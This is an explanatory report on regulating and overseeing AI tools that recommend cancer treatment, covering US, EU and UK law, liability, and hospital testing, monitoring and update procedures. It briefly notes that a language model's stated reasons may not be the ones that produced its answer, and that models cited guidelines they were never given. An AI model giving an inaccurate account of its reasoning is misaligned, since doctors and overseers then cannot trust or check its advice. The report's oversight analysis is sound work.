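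On this reading, the doctor must be able to check the recommendation against its sources, but nobody has to be able to follow the model's internal calculation. The FDA asks for a plain-language summary of the general approach, the data and the validation studies, and it names AI techniques as one possible approach. It applies the same standard to complex and proprietary software. A chatbot that quotes the relevant guideline passage and shows which of the patient's details it used could plausibly meet this standard.

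The FDA wants doctors to understand how the software's logic applied to the particular patient. A language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, and even if it quotes a source accurately, its recommendation may rest on something else. In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the agency's criteria partly because doctors can't tell which variables influenced the result, a weakness shared by a language model used on its own.

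Checking the sources is also slow, as the Brazilian study showed, and many doctors would not finish such a review even if the software made it possible. The legal criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a product could formally meet it while its users rely on the product almost completely. A retrieval tool that cites short passages probably has a good case for exemption, and a chatbot that gives only a regimen and its own reasons probably does not, but FDA guidance has not settled either case. Usability tests, which the FDA says some developers may need, would be better evidence than a label telling doctors to use their judgement.

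### How two European laws combine

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as treatment. The EU has no equivalent of the four US criteria. Software usually counts as a device if it uses a patient's own data, but generally not if it only searches a guideline. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that software that checks prescriptions against patient data is a device. The MDR places software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority, must assess products in these classes before sale.

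Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that an AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. Only some devices that makers can certify themselves, such as certain class I devices, may fall outside this category. Of the four invented tools, the chatbot, the dose adviser and the slide model would almost certainly be high-risk. The slide model would probably come under the EU's parallel regulation for laboratory tests.

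It is less clear whether the AI Act covers the guideline lookup, even when the lookup uses patient data and counts as a device. The Act does not generally cover software that only executes rules written by people. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, includes expert systems and knowledge-based systems in its list of AI types. A coded guideline could be covered or not, depending on whether it draws inferences or only follows branches.

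Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must meet requirements for data quality, risk management, documentation, logging, accuracy and human oversight. Article 14 requires makers to design each system so that users can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

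Awareness is a modest safeguard, since planted errors misled the Pakistani doctors despite their training. But Article 14 gives a regulator grounds to ask how the display helps a doctor notice a mistake, and asking this is more useful than telling doctors to be careful.

### The postponed dates

The Omnibus sets two dates for high-risk AI systems, and people can easily apply the wrong one to hospital software. The date for medical devices is 2 August 2028, a year later than in the original Act. The earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

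MedTech Europe, an industry trade body, had wanted a larger change, with the AI requirements applying to medical devices only through the device regulations. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it complains that industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany, while medical technology did not. The final text moves machinery to a section of the Act where product law is the main framework, but leaves medical devices where they were. The European Commission can still limit AI Act duties that duplicate those in device law. It has also proposed revising the MDR to make device law the main framework for medical devices, so the arrangement could change again before 2028.

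The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which could affect public hospitals. A company could benefit from launching in July 2028 and then changing its product as little as possible. Oncology software needs frequent updates, so the effect of this exemption depends largely on whether a new guideline edition or a new underlying model counts as a significant design change. Replacing the model seems much more likely to count than updating the guidelines. The MDR continues to apply throughout this period.

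### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates medical devices mainly through the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives. The EU's AI Act does not apply there. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The 2002 regulations have allowed manufacturers to put much decision support software in the lowest risk class and certify it themselves. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has planned to move more software into higher classes, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on AI in health care. NHS organisations in England must manage the clinical risks of the software they deploy.

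### Who answers for harm

Courts have decided few cases about AI treatment advice, so predictions of how they would rule rest on general negligence law. Under that law, courts mainly ask whether the doctor gave the care expected of a competent doctor in that field, not whether the doctor followed the AI's advice. In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and their view stands up to logical scrutiny.

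| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong | Negligent if a competent doctor would have noticed; the maker may also be liable | Usually no harm from the advice and no claim |
| Advice is right | Little risk if the treatment is standard; an unusual treatment needs justifying if it harms the patient | Negligent only if the treatment given instead was below the accepted standard |

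An oncologist who followed software advice to give bevacizumab to a patient with severe bleeding could hardly blame the software, because the drug's label warns against this. If the software recommended six months of chemotherapy and the oncologist gave three, they could cite NICE's guideline in their defence, even if the cancer returned. The software's record of the disagreement could still count against them, so a short note explaining the decision would help.

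These rules make it safest for doctors to follow software when it recommends what they would have done anyway. Following an unusual suggestion carries more legal risk even if it is correct, although such a suggestion may add the most to a doctor's own judgment. This could change if using the software became part of normal practice, since ignoring it might then count as a lapse in care.

The hospital may be liable for its staff's negligence, and perhaps for its own if it bought an unsuitable tool or failed to keep it up to date. Makers are harder to hold liable in the US. Courts there have differed over whether software alone is a product, and a maker of a medical product can often meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Courts may therefore disagree with the surveyed US oncologists who considered developers responsible.

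A new EU directive on product liability makes the maker's position clearer by explicitly covering software. It will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will have to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

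### Why many cancer claims would fail

Even when someone has clearly made a mistake, the patient usually has to prove that it probably caused the harm. Let R₁ be the risk of relapse with the treatment given and R₀ the risk with the correct one. If the correct treatment never causes a relapse that the other would have prevented, the probability that the mistake caused a particular patient's relapse is:

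(R₁ − R₀) / R₁

The probability that a mistake caused the harm exceeds 50% only if the mistake more than doubled the risk. Suppose a court decided that a patient like the piano teacher should have had six months of chemotherapy instead of three. With the earlier estimates, her risk of relapse or death within three years was 44% instead of 40%, so the probability that the shorter course caused her relapse or death is (0.44 − 0.40) / 0.44, or 9%. Her claim would probably fail. In a hypothetical case where a drug raised a patient's risk of fatal bleeding from 1% to 5%, the probability that the drug caused a fatal bleed would be 80%.

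The House of Lords applied this reasoning under English law to a cancer patient in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor's negligence had delayed the patient's treatment and cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The patient lost because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay. Courts in many US states compensate patients for a lost chance, so a similar claim could succeed there.

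Lawsuits are a poor way to detect the errors that worry specialists most. A patient with pancreatic cancer who wrongly received only palliative treatment might lose a small chance of a cure, and in England a court would probably award nothing for that loss. If regulators leave such errors to the courts, the makers of these systems will have little financial reason to fix them.

### Lighter or stricter rules

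The Federation of American Hospitals (FAH, 2020) argued for lighter rules on the grounds that if a human makes the actual decision, the software only provides a "recommendation", however strongly it influences the result. On this view, the FDA had no authority to treat more influential advice as a device. The law firm King & Spalding similarly objected, in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, that the 2022 version added conditions to the third criterion that were not in the statute.

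The best argument for exempting the guideline lookup is practical. Cancer guidelines change quickly, and a tool that has to wait for review after an important update could give worse advice in the meantime. Heavy rules on purpose-built tools may also push doctors towards general chatbots, which have worse sources and would escape the rules.

The argument is less convincing for a language model that recommends a regimen. FAH's legal point may be right, but it assumes that the doctor's decision is an independent check, and experiments on automation bias show that it often is not. The exemption also shifts responsibility to doctors. A maker avoids review because doctors are expected to check the advice, and that expectation counts against them in court when they miss an error. Makers of exempt software do not have device makers' reporting duties, so reports of the same error at different hospitals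 may never be collected in one place. The public learned of Watson's dangerous suggestions from internal slides that reached journalists.

US rules do not always regulate riskier tools more strictly. Software that counts white blood cells on a slide is regulated as a medical device, but software that ranks chemotherapy drugs can be exempt. This makes some sense because a doctor can check a drug ranking against a trial report more easily than they can check a cell count, provided they have the time and knowledge to read the report.

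A reasonable compromise would exempt tools that look up well-sourced information from premarket review, but require their makers to register them, publish test results for each version and report serious errors. A tool that names a regimen without a checkable source should require premarket review. Neither rule would cover a doctor who pastes a case into a general chatbot, and only the hospital could notice this use.

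## Checks and human oversight before and during use

Many treatment tools reach doctors without a regulator's review, so much of the checking falls to hospitals. Tools with FDA authorisation need local checks too. Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues searched for trials and papers on 1,357 authorised AI medical devices of all kinds and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026).

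Hospitals have few examples to copy. Stetson, Choy and colleagues, in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence governance in oncology*, describe a comprehensive cancer centre's first year of AI governance, and write that nobody had reported an effective model for oncology before. A sensible procedure has six steps:

| Step | What the hospital records or measures | Who decides | What blocks progress |
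|---|---|---|---|
| Define the permitted use | Eligible patients, required facts, users, exclusions | AI committee | No accountable owner, or a use too broad to test |
| Test on local cases | Serious errors, unnoticed gaps in the record | Committee, after outside oncologists grade the answers | More serious errors than the agreed limit, or any failure on a known danger |
| Run a silent trial | The same errors on live cases, missing data, failed runs | Committee, with the hospital's IT staff | Clearly worse results than in the local test |
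| Introduce in stages | Changed decisions, time spent, errors that reach treatment | Committee and the tumour board's chair | More harmful changes than helpful ones, or a serious error that reaches a patient |
| Monitor | Errors in a monthly sample, overrides, results by patient group | The tool's owner | An error count above the agreed limit |
| Stop | The cause of the failure | The owner stops the tool, and only the committee can restart it | No restart until the tool passes the local test again |

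### Defining the permitted use

The framework in *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* (2026) includes a written dossier that defines a tool's permitted use, much as a drug label does. The dossier names the cancer type, the clinical setting, the input data, the user and the decision the tool supports. It also sets the limits of safe use and lists contraindications.

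A hospital might let oncologists use a tool to list guideline regimens for adults who have had surgery for stage II or III colon cancer. It might require T and N stage, the mismatch repair result and performance status, and exclude rectal cancer, where almost identical recommendations apply to different patients. The piano teacher would qualify, but a patient with metastases would not, even though the software would probably give a fluent answer.

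The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) recommends that a committee from several disciplines define acceptable uses, classify the risk and name accountable owners. For a treatment tool, the owner should be an oncologist with the authority to switch it off, and nobody with a financial interest in the tool should have a vote. The committee should also decide which general chatbots doctors may use and for what, because the documentation for one product doesn't cover the others.

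All of this is expert opinion, but there is also a statistical reason to keep the permitted use narrow. A hospital that tests a tool on 300 patients spread evenly across ten cancers has only 30 patients for each, which gives an imprecise estimate of how well the tool works for any one cancer.

### Testing on local cases

A tool that performed well elsewhere may not perform as well locally. The molecular tumour board tools that Frederickx and colleagues reviewed do not automatically take national drug rules into account. In earlier comparisons they cite, tools interpreted variants differently and recommended different treatments. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety a major gap in knowledge about medical AI.

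The hospital should take recent, consecutive patients who fit the permitted use and give the tool their documents as they stood before the board met. Tidying the records first would make the test too easy. Before grading starts, the committee has to define what counts as a serious error, such as suggesting a drug that the patient's biomarkers rule out. Two oncologists from other hospitals then grade each suggestion without knowing what the board decided. For future systems, Krollmann and colleagues recommend mandatory data fields, fixed guideline documents and standard prompts, which would also make a local test easier to repeat.

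Suppose the reviewers find no serious errors. To find the highest true error rate, *p*, that is still plausible, set the chance of a clean result in *n* patients to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a test finds no serious errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true error rate is about 3 divided by the number of patients tested. The 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05 (2.996), rounded. If there are no serious errors in 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%, and if there are none in 300, it could be about 1%. These are upper limits, so the true rate may well be lower. But at a rate of 1%, a hospital with 1,000 eligible patients a year would get about ten seriously wrong suggestions annually, which its doctors would have to catch.

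In the Mainz tumour board study, one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, recommended palliative treatment for none of the 17 patients. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* gives an upper limit of 20% for the true rate, while the rule of three gives 18%. The published limit is slightly higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which sets the limit at the rate where a zero count would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring.

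Finding even one or two errors raises the limit considerably:

| Serious errors found | 30 patients | 100 patients | 300 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 6.2% | 2.1% |

If the committee wants to rule out error rates above 1%, a single error in 300 patients blocks the next step. The hospital could continue the test, but it would need about 475 patients in total without a second error. If the vendor fixes the error, the count has to start again, because the fix creates a new version that hasn't been tested on anyone.

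The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 80%, finding no serious errors in 300 patients rules out rates above 1.25%, not 1%. Running each case three times would reveal unstable answers, but 100 patients run three times still count as 100 in the calculation. The test patients must also resemble the ones the tool will later advise on. If the hospital leaves out frail patients, the test doesn't measure how often the tool makes serious errors for them.

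The hospital should also write test cases for known dangers, such as the bleeding that should have stopped Watson from recommending bevacizumab. It should not use a tool that fails any of these cases, but passing them all does not lower the tool's estimated error rate.

A small hospital may need years to collect 300 suitable patients. It could share the test with neighbouring hospitals that use the same software version and guidelines, and then use a smaller sample of its own patients to check that the software reads its records correctly.

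### Running a silent trial

A tool that does well on past cases can fail on new patients. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing, when the researchers ran it on new patients without showing the results to clinicians. The infants' ages, the proportion with a blockage on each side, and the image format had all changed. After the researchers corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent trial data.

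This was one model outside oncology, but cancer software could fail for similar reasons. For instance, a laboratory might change how it words mismatch repair results, so that the software no longer finds them. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a system for running models in live medical records, adds that silent trials can uncover a badly chosen set of test cases. Developers sometimes select old cases using facts that nobody knew when the model would have run. If a hospital picks its test patients by final stage, the tool may perform well in testing but worse on patients who are still waiting for scans.

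Hospitals already run silent trials of other software. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at a children's hospital, which ran a model to predict length of stay for 1,052 heart patients' admissions over six months and collected the results month by month. Those predictions are easy to score because the hospital knows the actual length of stay once the child goes home. Treatment suggestions have no such correct answer to check against, so outside oncologists have to grade a sample, as in the local test.

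*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that researchers in the UK's NHS ran a chest X-ray tool in the same way before live use. They used the hidden results to choose its settings and prepare the safety case, a document that sets out a system's clinical risks.

There is no standard method for silent trials. A review found that researchers ran them in hugely different ways and that some trials used measures with no clinical value, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Melissa McCradden, a co-author who leads a project to write guidance, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

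For cancer treatment, the guidance should cover what to do when the output hidden from the doctors is right and they are about to make a mistake. Someone outside the treating team should read the outputs before treatment starts and be allowed to warn the team about a serious danger. These warnings would slightly weaken the trial, but withholding them could harm a patient.

### Introducing the tool in stages

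A silent trial can't measure how doctors respond to the advice, so the first visible use should involve only a few trained doctors and one type of cancer. The Mainz study, in which the board decided first, is a good model for this stage. The board's members did not know in advance which cases the models had processed, so they had no reason to prepare those cases less carefully.

The hospital then has two decisions to compare for each patient. Outside oncologists can grade every case in which the decision changed, without knowing which decision came first. If they judge more of the changes harmful than helpful, the hospital should not proceed with the tool, even if its suggestions were good on average.

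In the next stage, the board can see the advice earlier but has to discuss the patient again if it disagrees with the tool. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026), in *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, tested this kind of rule at four regional cancer hospitals. The results for boards with and without their software were:

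| | Board alone | Board with software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 226 | 147 |
| Preparation | 21.3 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| Decision | 15.6 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| Treatment plan changed within six months | 25.1% | 15.5% |

The time figures are plausible, since the work moves from the meeting to the preparation. The fall in changed plans is much weaker evidence of benefit. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan do not mention randomly assigning patients to the groups, and a change of plan may be a good response to new information. They also included only patients aged 20 to 60 without serious other illnesses, who are usually easier to treat. With the software, 14.7% of patients reportedly had a change in diagnosis or treatment, which is less than the 15.5% with a change in treatment alone, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

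Doctors also need training before they get access. In *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, a 2026 survey in Luxembourg, 76% of respondents asked for structured training. The errors from the hospital's local test would make good teaching material. However, the experiment in Pakistan shows that trained doctors still follow wrong advice.

Experts recommend introducing a tool gradually, but it seems nobody has tested this against introducing it everywhere at once. A hospital group could produce useful evidence at little extra cost by giving the tool to one board at a time in random order, as the clinics in Pennsylvania did with mortality forecasts.

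### Monitoring and stopping rules

Hospitals need to monitor a tool after release because its accuracy can drift. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends tracking calibration, differences between patient groups, alerts, overrides, near misses and harm. Most of these numbers are hard to interpret without an independent check. A falling override rate, for example, could mean that the tool has improved or that doctors have stopped checking its suggestions.

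As an independent check, outside oncologists can grade a random sample of suggestions every month. Suppose they grade 50 suggestions and the hospital accepts a serious error rate of 1%. If the hospital stopped the tool after a single serious error, it would do so in about 40% of months even if the true rate stayed at 1%. If it stopped the tool only after two or more serious errors in a month, false alarms would occur in about 9% of months, or roughly once a year. Under this second rule, if the true rate rose to 5%, the hospital would detect the problem in 72% of months and have a 92% chance of detecting it within two months.

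If an error reaches a patient, the tool's owner should stop its use the same day, find out whether other patients received similar advice, and report serious incidents to the manufacturer and the authorities where the law requires it. The hospital also needs a way to work without the tool, because a tumor board that has stopped preparing its own case summaries may find it hard to switch the software off.

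*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on AI oversight, found many calls for named owners, reporting routes and plans for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how hospitals put these into practice. Monitoring is well justified because researchers have measured drift, as in the US mortality model. Setting the alarm limit is a judgement about how many errors and false alarms a hospital will tolerate.

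### Why updates reopen the question

A local test applies to one version of the tool. A new underlying model, a reworded prompt or a different search setting can change answers that used to be correct. The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce changes and let the hospital keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

The hospital can start by running the new version on its stored cases. If 270 of 300 patients get the same treatment suggestion as before, the reviewers need to grade only the other 30. But a vendor who knows the stored cases can adjust the tool to fit them, so the hospital should keep them secret and replace some every year.

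This shortcut doesn't work after a guideline change, because an unchanged answer may now be wrong. For example, after atezolizumab was approved for stage III colon cancer, a tool that kept suggesting chemotherapy alone would have looked stable, but its answers would have been out of date for the 10 to 15% of patients with mismatch repair deficiency. The reviewers first have to correct the expected answers for every affected case, and the owner should block the tool for those patients until it passes.

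Guideline changes are becoming more frequent. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026) attributes this to faster trial results, rapid changes in drug labels and reimbursement, and a growing number of treatments that depend on biomarkers. A hospital that sees 200 eligible patients a year can't collect 300 new ones for every quarterly update. It may have to skip some model versions, update only the guideline documents, and then run a smaller test of the recommendations that changed.

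### Oversight at the point of decision

Suppose a tool has passed all these tests and the piano teacher's oncologist wants to use it. The oncologist first records their own plan, say six months of CAPOX. The experiments suggest that this limits the influence of wrong advice but also reduces the benefit of good advice.

The software should check that the record contains every required fact before it suggests a treatment. If a patient's mismatch repair result is missing, the screen should list the missing test and show no regimen. A simple program can do this without a language model. The rule-based system that Ashrafi and colleagues built has a separate module for missing facts, which treats stage, performance status, earlier treatment and confirmation of the biomarker as critical. The assessment can continue without some other details, such as whether the patient has brain metastases. The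 system correctly labelled 87% of the synthetic cases with insufficient information, compared with 58% for GPT-4o with a checklist. Because oncologists can disagree about which facts are essential, a tumour board should agree on its list before using such a system.

Once the record is complete, each claim in the advice should come with the guideline passage that supports it, the guideline's date and the patient details that make the passage apply. A citation alone is not enough, because a model can cite a guideline without having been given its text. In the Mainz study, the prompt told the models to follow the German guideline first, but the researchers did not provide the text, so the models cited it from memory.

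Cases that the system can't handle safely should go to the tumour board. A language model's stated confidence is a poor way to identify them. It is better to refer a case when the patient falls outside the permitted use, repeated runs name different treatments, or the suggestion conflicts with the doctor's recorded plan. None of these criteria will catch an error that the doctor and every run share. The board has limited time, so the hospital should use the silent trial to count how many patients would be referred. If half would be, the tool will probably add to the board's workload.

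### Signatures and the cost of checking

Hospitals often meet the demand for human oversight by having a doctor sign the plan. The signature records who accepted the advice, but a doctor can sign without opening any of the sources. It may even weaken oversight if others assume the signer has checked the plan.

To oversee AI advice effectively, a doctor needs the relevant facts, enough expertise to spot a mistake, enough time and the authority to reject the advice. A hospital can look for signs that these conditions hold. A doctor who approves 30 plans in ten minutes, for example, has not checked them properly. If the hospital records the software version, the important inputs and the doctor's reason for following or rejecting unusual advice, others can reconstruct what happened.

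A local test of 300 patients would take two reviewers a combined 950 hours if each worked at the Brazilian oncologist's pace of about 95 minutes per plan. It would take them a combined 100 hours if they looked only for serious errors and each spent ten minutes per patient.

Checking the tool's suggestions also takes time in everyday use. At five minutes per patient and 30 patients a week, one doctor checking before the board meeting would spend two and a half hours. If eight board members did the checks together during the meeting, they would spend 20 hours of staff time. One doctor should therefore check the claims that could change treatment beforehand, such as drug, dose, order and contraindications, and bring any doubts to the board. If the checks take longer than the tool saves, the hospital needs evidence that the tool improves decisions to justify using it.

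### ESMO's guidance and ASCO's principles

The most specific guidance for oncology is the *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025), or ELCAP. Twenty experts wrote it between November 2024 and February 2025 using a Delphi process, in which a panel comments and votes on draft statements over several rounds to reach agreement. Its 23 statements cover tools for patients, tools for health professionals, and background systems that work inside the hospital's records.

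Treatment advice for doctors belongs to the second type. According to Healthcare in Europe's *New 3-tier framework sets safety standards for LLMs in oncology*, the panel wants these tools to be formally validated and continuously monitored, with transparent limitations and explicit human accountability for clinical decisions. For background systems, it adds testing before deployment, institutional governance and renewed validation when processes or data sources change. A tool that reads the whole record and suggests a regimen arguably belongs to both types, so a hospital should apply both sets of requirements.

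ELCAP covers only assistive models under human oversight and leaves systems that act without a direct prompt to future guidance. An agent that searches the literature and writes a plan for a doctor to review could count as assistive, but one that orders a gene test by itself would not. The difference matters for safety because the doctor cannot stop the second agent's action by rejecting its advice.

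ASCO's principles are broader and cover every kind of AI. ASCO published six in May 2024 and updated them a year later, according to The ASCO Post's *ASCO and AI in Oncology*. They address transparency, informed patients and clinicians, fairness, accountability, oversight and privacy, and a human-centred approach. A task force of about a dozen people, including doctors, patients and policy experts, wrote the original version, according to Healio's *ASCO principles designed to guide development, 'responsible use' of AI in oncology* (2024).

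ASCO wants patients to know when AI is used in decisions about their care, and the US oncologists surveyed by Hantel would probably support this. But ELCAP is more useful to a hospital testing a tool, because the terms "transparency" and "formal validation" don't specify how many patients to test or when to stop. Smiley, Reategui-Rivera and colleagues write in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis* that nobody knows how far researchers and developers follow ASCO's principles.

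Both documents, the committees, the staged introduction and most referral rules are based on expert consensus. Experiments support having clinicians record their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, and silent trials have exposed faults, though mostly outside cancer treatment. Consensus is a reasonable basis for precautions that take little effort, such as naming an owner, but more demanding measures, such as having a second doctor check every plan, should be tested in trials.

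### Reporting standards

Reporting standards list what researchers should include in a paper. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, covers studies that develop or test language models, and its items include the model version, the prompts and the data. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers the first small studies of decision support with real patients. Its items include how doctors used the tool, what training they had, which errors occurred and whether the developers changed the system during the study.

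*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* explains that language models need their own reporting standard partly because they can answer the same question differently each time and their training data may include the test cases. If a study doesn't report its prompts and the model version, a hospital can't repeat the test or tell whether the result applies to the product it is being offered.

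Many papers leave these details out. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) reports that researchers applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of language models in kidney medicine and found that the studies often described their data incompletely and often omitted their prompting methods, and that few discussed bias or practical use.

When a hospital buys a tool, it can check the vendor's test results against TRIPOD-LLM and any claim about use in clinics against DECIDE-AI. A vendor could satisfy every item in both standards and still report a high rate of dangerous suggestions, so a complete report justifies starting the local test but doesn't replace it.
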